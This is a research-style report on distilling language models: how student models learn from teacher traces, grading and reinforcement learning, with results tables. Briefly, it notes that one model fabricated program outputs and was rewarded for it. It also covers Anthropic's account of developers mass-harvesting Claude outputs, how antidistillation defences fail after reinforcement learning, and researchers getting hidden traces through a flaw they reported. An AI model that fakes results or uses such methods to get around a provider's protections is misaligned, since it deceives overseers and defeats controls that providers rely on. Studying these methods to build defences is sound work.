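Repeating the same tasks helped less than it did in mathematics. When Raoof and colleagues collected more attempts at each task, the student model stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. They then rewrote 997 of the tasks into more than 21,000 variants, and scores kept rising even though the underlying problems were the same.

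**Grading** gives a verdict on something the student wrote. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A grade carries one full bit of information if the student succeeds half the time, but only 0.29 bits on average if it succeeds 5% of the time. That is far less than a trace of several thousand tokens carries, but the grade responds to mistakes the student actually makes, which the teacher's solutions may never contain. Grading also works for tasks without a single right answer, such as writing a report. The grader can then score the work against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and each criterion can add at most one more bit.

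A developer can also use grades to decide which attempts to learn from. *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (2026) gives more weight to attempts that a judge confidently rates as good, and to those in which the student was uncertain. If the grader explains its verdict, the developer can train on the explanation too.

**Writing tasks for reinforcement learning** gives the student a problem and preferably a way to check the result, but no solution to copy. The student can attempt each task several times, so 20,000 tasks with eight attempts each give 160,000 scored attempts without any further use of the teacher.

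The choice of tasks also matters in reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues trained the same student on eight different sets of tasks. Its average score on three benchmarks started at 15.1% and ended between 14.1% and 21.7%, depending on the set. Repeated runs differed by about 2 points. The best set consisted of programming-contest problems recast as short functions, with generated descriptions and tests. Training on it raised the student's SWE-bench score from 23.7% to 35.7%, although none of the tasks involved editing several files. On another set of contest problems, the student rarely succeeded during training, and its average didn't improve.

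### How Anthropic's account compares

In February 2026, Anthropic reported signs of all four uses in requests it attributed to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The requests concentrated on a few skills, especially programming and work with tools. Similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some requests were for Claude to grade answers against rubrics, so that it served as a reward model, which scores attempts in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also described developers generating tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning.

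Controlled experiments support several of these choices. Guha and colleagues found that a few good sources can beat a broad mixture, which fits the focus on narrow skills. Raoof and colleagues found large gains from demonstrations with tools and from well-chosen tasks for reinforcement learning. These experiments show that such data can work, but Anthropic's account is the only evidence that these developers collected it from Claude for that purpose.

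The case for rubric grading is weaker. Anthropic does not report how much the grades improved anyone's model. Guha and colleagues tested a model as a judge of answers and found no benefit, but they used it only to filter the teacher's responses, not to guide the student's own attempts.

DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response. Lee and colleagues found that training on similar reasoning, written backward from the answer, made their student model worse at mathematics. A large collection of it may therefore be less useful than its size suggests.

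Repeated prompt forms are probably better evidence of automation than of what makes good data. A program that fills in one form thousands of times is easy to write, and the questions inside can still vary. The rewriting experiment suggests that varied wording is better for the student model. Anthropic's account may also overstate how common repetition is, since repetition is one of the signs it looks for and a campaign with more varied requests would be harder to notice.

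## When does training on a stronger model's output fail to help?

Training on a stronger model's output can fail to help the student model, or even harm it, when the traces don't suit the student, when the data covers only one subject, or when the examples leave out the reasoning. In one comparison, four out of five students learned less from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, than from those of QwQ-32B, which is about one-twentieth the size. In another study, training on mathematics traces raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 13% to 52% but lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 69% to 42%. Most of these students were far smaller than any model a serious rival would train.

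### Style without ability

The best-known warning about imitation predates reasoning models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. Paid raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models did no better than before fine-tuning on tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming, and more data sometimes made them worse.

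The student models had copied ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout. Asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best student wrote an introduction and a list of differences, much as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss the errors.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked far better than imitating it broadly. Training on about 6,000 synthetic factual questions with ChatGPT's answers greatly improved a student model on a test of such questions, while training on 100,000 general outputs didn't help on the same test. Starting from a larger model also helped more than adding imitation data, so Gudibande and colleagues advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of imitating.

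Later results with reasoning traces overturned part of this. The large gains on AIME can't come from sounding confident, because each answer is a whole number. Traces also contain a style worth copying, the habit of checking. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that the tokens whose likelihood changed most when students trained on long traces were mainly words such as "wait" and "But". The advice about base models has held up, since the *LIMO* examples improved an older Qwen model much less than a newer one of the same size.

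### When the bigger teacher taught less

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models (the teachers) solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They then trained five base models, which had only been pretrained, on each teacher's responses separately. They ran each of the 55 pairings with three sets of responses from the teacher, so a single lucky set can't explain the results. The table shows average scores, in percent, for five of the teachers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

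| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

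Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 6 points higher than QwQ-32B, but every student model scored 5 to 8 points lower when trained on its outputs instead of QwQ-32B's. R1 was also a worse teacher than QwQ-32B for four students, though the gap for the largest was only 0.3 points, too small to be meaningful. A teacher with 4 billion parameters did about as well as QwQ-32B. Across all the teachers, the students' final scores had an average rank correlation of 0.01 with the teacher's size and 0.23 with the teacher's own score.

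Similarity between models in the same family may explain some of this. Four of the five students are Qwen models, as are QwQ-32B and the 4-billion-parameter teacher, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were poor teachers for all five students. But family doesn't explain everything, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking is also a Qwen model, and the Llama student did best with a Qwen teacher.

The best commercial teacher can also depend on the test. In *The Distillation Game*, the small Llama student scored highest on GSM8K after training on GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, but highest on MATH after training on Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

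### Measuring whether a trace suits a student

A trace that the student could have written itself teaches it little, and one that is too foreign is hard to learn from. Yang and colleagues combined the two problems in one number, the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the untrained student gives to the $k$-th token of the trace, and $r_k$ is that token's rank among the student's possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely. $-\log p_k$ is called surprisal. A lower ratio is better.

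If the student gives its top-ranked token a probability of 0.9, that token's surprisal is 0.105 and its ratio of rank to surprisal is 1/0.105 = 9.5. A token in second place with a probability of 0.1 has a ratio of 2/2.3 = 0.87, and a token in 60th place with a probability of 0.001 has a ratio of 60/6.9 = 8.7. The best traces, which have low ratios, therefore contain many tokens that the student ranks highly but gives a low probability.

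The ratio's average rank correlation with the students' final scores was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. The correlation drops to 0.70 if ranks are capped at 50 instead of 100, so part of the ratio's success may come from a well-chosen cap. When the ratio was used to pick one trace per problem from 33 candidates, students scored 6 to 8 points higher than with random picks. Selecting 5,000 traces this way required 165,000 candidates.

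Choosing a teacher takes much less data, because 200 traces from each candidate are enough. With six candidates, the teacher chosen using the ratio was within 2 points of the best one for every student. But it was the same teacher, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, all five times, so this test doesn't show that the ratio can be used to match different students to different teachers.

The ratio also doesn't clearly work outside mathematics. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used it to select traces for answering questions from several documents. Across four student models, it did no better overall than surprisal.

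### Small students and long traces

A student's size also affects which training data helps it. Li, Yue and colleagues trained ten students on 7,500 problems from MATH, once with long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and once with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows eight of the students' average scores on five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Student | Long traces | Short solutions |
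|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long traces. Teacher size had a similar but weaker effect. Switching from a 3-billion-parameter teacher to a 72-billion-parameter one lowered the smallest Qwen student's average by 3.5 points and raised the largest one's by 6.5. Some of the largest students' advantage may come from the training method, because the researchers trained them with LoRA and used full fine-tuning for the smaller ones. But the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students also had full fine-tuning and still did better with long traces, so the training method can't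 explain their results.

Mixing long traces with short solutions helped the small students. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, which was better than with either kind alone.

A small student's lack of knowledge may matter more than its size. A version of the 1.5-billion-parameter student that specialises in mathematics lost much less performance when trained on long traces. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's smallest student, which did well on MATH500, also started from a mathematics model of that size. Small students can therefore learn from long traces if they start from a suitable model and have enough data.

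In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran the experiment with the original code and data and found a more basic problem. They also tested the students before training, and in most cases distillation had made them worse. The comparison between long and short traces had therefore mostly measured which kind did less harm to students that were already good at this kind of mathematics.

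Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points. Most students now improved. The smallest students learned better from the short-answer teacher on only two of the ten tasks where training on both long and short traces consistently helped. The pattern was more common when the two teachers differed in size, occurring on eight of eleven tasks. But where one teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's.

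The stronger teacher's advantage came mainly from solving more problems, which gave its students more correct examples. The earlier experiment had removed that advantage by keeping only problems that both teachers solved. The tests were small and most results came from single runs, so the result on any one task is weak evidence. Still, a developer with a small student model has more reason to check whether the data helps at all than to avoid strong teachers.

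### Rewriting the traces

A developer can also rewrite the traces to suit the student, which requires only their text. *TeacherGRPO* instead changes the teacher, which requires access to its parameters, so a rival couldn't do this with a closed commercial model.

Luo and colleagues trained a model to rewrite R1's traces. They rewarded it when the new version was easy for the student model to predict and contained no failed steps, meaning steps from an approach that R1 later abandoned. Of 30,000 traces, they rewrote the 8,819 that had such steps. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, averaged over six mathematics tests and two general ones.

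| Training data | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 48.7 | 70.0 |
| R1's traces | 51.8 | 56.3 |
| Traces with failed steps removed from the set | 50.9 | 56.4 |
| Those traces replaced by cleaner ones from R1 | 52.7 | 57.6 |
| Those traces replaced by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own | 51.5 | 70.5 |
| Those traces rewritten | 54.2 | 71.1 |

Rewriting added 2.4 points in mathematics and almost 15 on the general tests. Over three training runs, the average gains were 2.6 points in mathematics and 14.2 on the general tests. The mathematics gain is small but consistent, and was achieved without further requests to R1.

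Mixing in text that the student would naturally write seems to have protected what it already knew, which explains the large general gain more simply than better teaching does. The student got nearly all of that gain when the replacement traces came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is essentially the student itself. Rewriting also improved the two Llama students in mathematics, by about 2.4 points each, but they gained only 1.4 and 3.5 points on the general tests.

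Li, Shi and colleagues start with the student model's own attempts. A second model corrects them against the supplied documents, and is given the right answer only when the attempt was wrong. The researchers then run each version through the untrained student and keep the one that gives it the highest confidence in the right answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and also tested it on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset it was not trained on.

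| Training data | MuSiQue (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| New reasoning written without the student's draft | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| Student's drafts, corrected | 58.4 | 68.6 |

Training on answers alone produced most of the gain on the training task but none on the other set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Two small Gemma students lost 15 and 19 points there, though a smaller Qwen student gained 22. The corrected drafts beat both answers and unedited traces on both sets for all four students. For Qwen3-8B, they beat answers by 2 points on the training task and 21 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so a developer who tested only on the training task would have missed the larger difference.

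Neither team tested a student with more than 8 billion parameters.

### What the student forgets

Gains in mathematics often come with losses elsewhere. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics did not transfer those gains to other subjects. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using Qwen3-32B traces that ended in correct answers.

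| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 |

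The student improved at science and planning without training on either, so the benefit of training on the traces extended beyond mathematics. Its scores fell most on tasks that need little reasoning. A score of 2.3% seems to reflect a failure to reply in the required format more than lost knowledge, but that failure would still be a fault in a product.

When the student trained on short responses from the same teacher, its AIME score rose only to 16.0% and its IFEval score fell just as far, to 41.4%, so long reasoning wasn't the only cause of the drop. Reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions left IFEval at 70.0%, which means the questions didn't cause it either.

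A developer can limit the damage by adding general examples, as DeepSeek did. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes Nvidia doing the same for a 49-billion-parameter student based on Llama-3.3-70B. The student's IFEval score after fine-tuning was still only 81.9%, down from the original model's 92.1%. Further training, including a short run on following instructions, raised the score to 89.2%. So forgetting also affects larger students, but a developer with the resources can undo most of it.

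Stopping fine-tuning earlier may also help. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reasoning on unfamiliar tasks first improved during fine-tuning and then declined. Training on the same traces five or six times raised mathematics scores in other experiments, but it may also weaken reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, which those scores don't measure.

### Reasoning models that stop reasoning

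A student that is already a reasoning model can stop writing reasoning traces if its training examples lack them. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on chemistry questions with responses that explained the answers but had no separate trace. During training, they measured how often each model still wrote a complete trace, regardless of its quality.

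Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing traces for chemistry questions. Their chemistry accuracy still rose, to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen only an improvement.

The cost appeared in mathematics. With its default training format, Qwen3-8B ended up writing a valid trace for only 60% of GSM8K questions, and its accuracy was 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it wrote one. Its accuracy on the remaining questions must then have been about

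$$\frac{80 - 0.6 \times 98}{0.4} = 53\%$$

The model could still reason well but often didn't.

Small formatting details had a large effect. A Llama model distilled from R1 still produced valid reasoning traces on 71% of chemistry questions when the training examples included an empty pair of reasoning markers, but on none when the examples omitted the markers. Excluding the empty section from the loss, so that training never rewards the model for skipping its reasoning, prevented much of the collapse in valid traces in three of the four models.

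Reasoning written by GPT-5 mini also worked well for those three models, but it failed for Olmo-3-7B, which then wrote complete traces for only 22% of GSM8K questions. Teacher traces are therefore not needed to preserve a student's reasoning, and they don't always preserve it.

### Students near the frontier

The main gap in the evidence is that few controlled experiments test strong students. Most use students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and far more capable teachers, whereas a serious rival starts with a model close to the frontier.

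*Llama-Nemotron* reports one of the few results for a very large student. Nvidia shrank Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to 253 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on data that included about 3.9 million reasoning examples. R1 was the main reasoning teacher. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Student after fine-tuning | DeepSeek-R1 | Student after reinforcement learning |
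|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 66.4 | 71.5 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| MATH500 | 66.2 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 97.0 |

A very large student can therefore gain a lot from traces. The student came close to its teacher through fine-tuning, but passed it on three of these four tests only after reinforcement learning. Nvidia's researchers argue that distillation limits how good a student can get, especially when its base model is better than the teacher's. The pairing study fits this, since none of the 55 students scored higher than their teachers.

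A student may still surpass its teacher. If a teacher solves a problem in half its attempts and the developer discards the failures, the student trains only on successes and could become more reliable than the teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that weaker teachers could improve stronger students, but during pretraining, which is very different from fine-tuning on traces.

DeepSeek ran a smaller test on DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), replacing short worked solutions with data derived from R1 raised the model's score from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH500 and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench. Its average response on MATH500 doubled in length, to about 1,500 tokens.

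Both students were large, but neither was a reasoning model beforehand, so much of their gain may have come from learning to reason at length. A rival in 2026 would probably start with a model that already reasons at length. That model would have less to gain from learning the habit and, as the chemistry experiment showed, could lose it if trained on the wrong data.

Other results suggest that a strong student would use the data better. QwQ-32B's advantage over R1 as a teacher almost disappeared with the largest student in the pairing study, and the benefit of long traces grew steadily with size among the Qwen students. But that benefit was only about 4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so size alone doesn't predict it. Small students' scores on school competitions are little help in estimating how many traces a near-frontier student would need.

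## How does reinforcement learning change the amount needed?

A developer that can run reinforcement learning probably needs fewer traces from a teacher model, and can use worse ones, because the traces only have to get the student model to succeed occasionally. Reinforcement learning can then make those successes reliable. In experiments from September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues trained a small Llama model with about 8,000 traces. It averaged 19.8% on three mathematics tests after fine-tuning on the traces, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone, and 30.5% after both. These results show that worse traces can be enough, but the researchers didn't test how few are needed, because they didn't vary the number of traces in the combined runs.

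### Why occasional success is enough

Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own marked attempts, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes a common way of using the marks. Each attempt gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are over all attempts at that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, its advantage is 7.9 and each failure's is −0.13, so training strongly favours the success. If all 64 fail, every reward equals the mean and the student learns nothing from the problem.

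Suppose a student has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} = 0.47$$

If the student's chance per attempt were 0.01%, its chance of at least one success would be 0.006. Across 1,000 such problems, the 1% student would get some reward on about 474 and the 0.01% student on about 6. Yet their pass@1 scores differ by only one point, which would be hard to notice on an ordinary benchmark. Traces that raise a student from 0.01% to 1% therefore look almost useless right after fine-tuning but can be very valuable once reinforcement learning begins. With fewer attempts, such as the 16 per problem that DeepSeek used, the 1% student would get a reward on only 15% of the problems.

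Reinforcement learning also changes which problems the developer needs traces for. Suppose it has 10,000 problems with known answers, and its student solves 8,000 of them at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can work on those 8,000 without a teacher, so the developer needs traces for at most the other 2,000. The developer still needs a reliable way to check the student's answers.

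### Reinforcement learning against distillation

Javaheri and colleagues trained two copies of each of eight base models on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating one teacher trace per problem. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained by reinforcement learning. The team then gave five students both kinds of training in sequence. None of the five had more than 3 billion parameters, because the team lacked the computing power for larger ones. The table shows average scores, in percent, on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math, another version of the MATH benchmark.

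| Student | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |

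Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every student except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model tended to write a Python program and then make up the program's output, which was often right. Reinforcement learning rewarded this habit, while distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no such programs.

Combining training on traces with reinforcement learning gave the best average score for all five students that received both. But the traces added only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen students, and in another test with Qwen2.5 models, earlier distillation made no difference to the final result. The evidence that traces help reinforcement learning comes mainly from the small Llama and Gemma models, which gained 6 to 7 points from them.

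The comparison also favours students that write short answers, because the tests cut off every response at 2,048 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.0% before training but only 54.4% after training on traces from Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. Students trained on long traces write long responses, so many of this student's responses were probably cut off. The main result therefore shows that reinforcement learning beats imitating short solutions, but doesn't establish that it beats imitating long reasoning.

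### Why DeepSeek found the opposite

DeepSeek ran a similar comparison with two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the distilled copy performed much better. DeepSeek had trained that copy on its 800,000 examples and the other with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
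|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek trained its student on about 100 times as many examples as Javaheri and colleagues used, with a far stronger teacher. Its mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, three times the limit in the other team's tests. When Javaheri and colleagues tested an R1-distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model under that limit, it scored 90.2% on MATH500, 4 points below DeepSeek's figure, and its average score was slightly below that of a model trained by reinforcement learning. The two teams' results don't really conflict, because a large set of long traces from a much better model can beat reinforcement learning alone even if a small set of short traces may not.

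Whether a developer needs a teacher depends on its starting model. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning alone on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Both models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. A later 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024. With a 671-billion-parameter base model, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 15.6% to 77.9%. That model, R1-Zero, used no teacher traces, but its training took about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps with 512 attempts each).

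DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's base model on a small set of traces, "thousands" of long examples, before reinforcement learning began. R1-Zero had generated the original reasoning. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable responses and had DeepSeek-V3 polish them, with human annotators setting the style. This was mainly to make the reasoning pleasant to read, since R1-Zero's responses sometimes mixed Chinese and English. R1's final AIME 2024 score was 79.8%, only 2 points above R1-Zero's, and that gap includes the effect of all R1's later training. The starting set is good evidence that a few thousand traces can establish a way of writing, but R1-Zero had already learned the mathematics without them.

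Alibaba took a similar approach with its largest Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the starting traces came from QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba model. The company recommends using as few examples and training steps as possible at this stage, so the model can find better methods during reinforcement learning. For that later stage, it used just 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Over 170 training steps, the 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

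### Does practice add new ability?

If reinforcement learning can only make a student more reliable at problems it already sometimes solves, the developer still needs a teacher for the problems it never solves. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva Math, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

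With so many attempts, a model may sometimes guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the untrained model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one response had sound reasoning, so guessing can't explain most of the successes.

By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, which suggests that training on R1's traces gave it abilities the base model lacked. This result comes from only one student, which had trained on 800,000 examples. A small set of traces may not have the same effect, since a student trained on 17,000 traces showed no evidence of new ability in the earlier OlympiadBench test.

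Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in their own student models. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more when $k$ was large. Reinforcement learning after distillation then raised pass@1 by making the model more reliable on some problems it had solved only occasionally.

They offer the tentative explanation that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on a teacher's traces treat unlikely solutions differently. Suppose a problem has two good methods, and the student uses the first successfully in 5% of its attempts and the second in 0.01%. In 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of finding the first and a 0.6% chance of finding the second. Reinforcement learning will therefore strengthen the first method but rarely encounter the second. If a teacher's trace uses the second method, the student gives the trace a low probability,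 so the loss is high and fine-tuning makes the method more likely. The distilled student then has a better chance on later problems that only the second method can solve. But it may also try methods it can't carry out properly, which lowers its score when it gets only one attempt.

This is why *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* recommends judging defences against distillation by what a student model can solve in many attempts (pass@k). A defence that lowers the student's single-attempt success rate (pass@1) but leaves pass@k high may do little against a developer that goes on to train the student with reinforcement learning.

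The limit that Yue and colleagues found may not apply to all reinforcement learning. Their main mathematics runs used fairly small problem sets, and pass@k improved slightly when they gave the student 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model when training follows a planned sequence of problems, or curriculum. As such methods improve, fewer problems will need a teacher's trace.

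### When traces come from summaries

Javaheri and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning makes up for hidden traces. They had a small model expand reasoning summaries into full traces, then compared training on these with training on the original traces. The student was Llama-3.2-3B and the teacher was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose traces are visible. Scores are in percent.

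| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Expanded summaries | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on expanded summaries was behind the other student on all three tests. Afterwards, it roughly matched the other student on the two harder tests, but on GSM8K it was 12 points behind and did worse than a student that had never seen the teacher's outputs. A second round of both kinds of training, on harder problems, removed that gap and raised its score to 49.0%. But gaps of 2.6 and 1.8 points then appeared on Minerva Math and MATH500, so the two kinds of trace may not be fully equivalent over longer training.

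The summaries helped only after they were expanded. A student trained directly on them did no better after reinforcement learning than one that skipped distillation. Training on solutions the small model wrote without the summaries did not help either, so the useful information must have come from the teacher.

The team repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. It had obtained full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini through a flaw that it reported to the companies, so it could compare those traces with expanded summaries. The summaries and full traces again gave similar results after reinforcement learning.

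These results are weak evidence about the value of a frontier model's traces. After reinforcement learning, students that had trained on full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini averaged 29.1% and 28.8%, slightly less than the 30.5% reached with the open Qwen teacher. The problems were probably too easy to need a better teacher. For example, one problem is to count the orders in which a person can eat seven pieces of fruit, and Claude's two-sentence summary contains the whole calculation. A summary of a 20,000-token trace would leave out much more. The experiments also covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether the approach works for long programming tasks.

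### When the provider alters the text

A provider can also change its model's word choices to make the text worse for training, a technique called antidistillation sampling. Javaheri and colleagues applied it at several strengths, measured by how much it lowered the teacher's own accuracy. The table shows average scores, in percent, on the same three tests. The two students had different teachers and were trained on different problems.

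| Traces | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Teacher 10% less accurate | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Teacher 30% less accurate | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Teacher 86% less accurate | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

Low and moderate alteration of the traces caused a clear loss for the Qwen student after distillation, and reinforcement learning removed that loss. The paper's title, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, is based partly on this result. But after reinforcement learning, even the unaltered traces left this student only 0.3 points above the copy trained by reinforcement learning alone, so there was almost no benefit for the defence to prevent.

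The Llama student is a better test because unaltered traces still gave it an advantage of 3.6 points after reinforcement learning. Altered traces removed that advantage and left it 2 to 3 points below the copy that never had a teacher. So the defence worked in the only case where unaltered traces gave a lasting advantage. But even the weaker setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by a tenth, which few paying customers would accept. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may have done worse simply because its teacher was worse.

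### On-policy distillation

A student that has only imitated a teacher's traces may not have learned to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response and the teacher give its probabilities for each next token. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains that the loss can be the same as in other white-box distillation, even though the student wrote the text. This loss is the gap between the two models' distributions at each token, summed over the response.

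Suppose the student starts the divisor problem with 1071 = 2 × 462 + 157. The teacher strongly favours 147 as the last number, so the loss shows exactly where the mistake is. At the next token, the teacher may favour a word that begins a correction. Reinforcement learning would only mark the whole attempt wrong, and a collection of the teacher's own traces might never contain this mistake.

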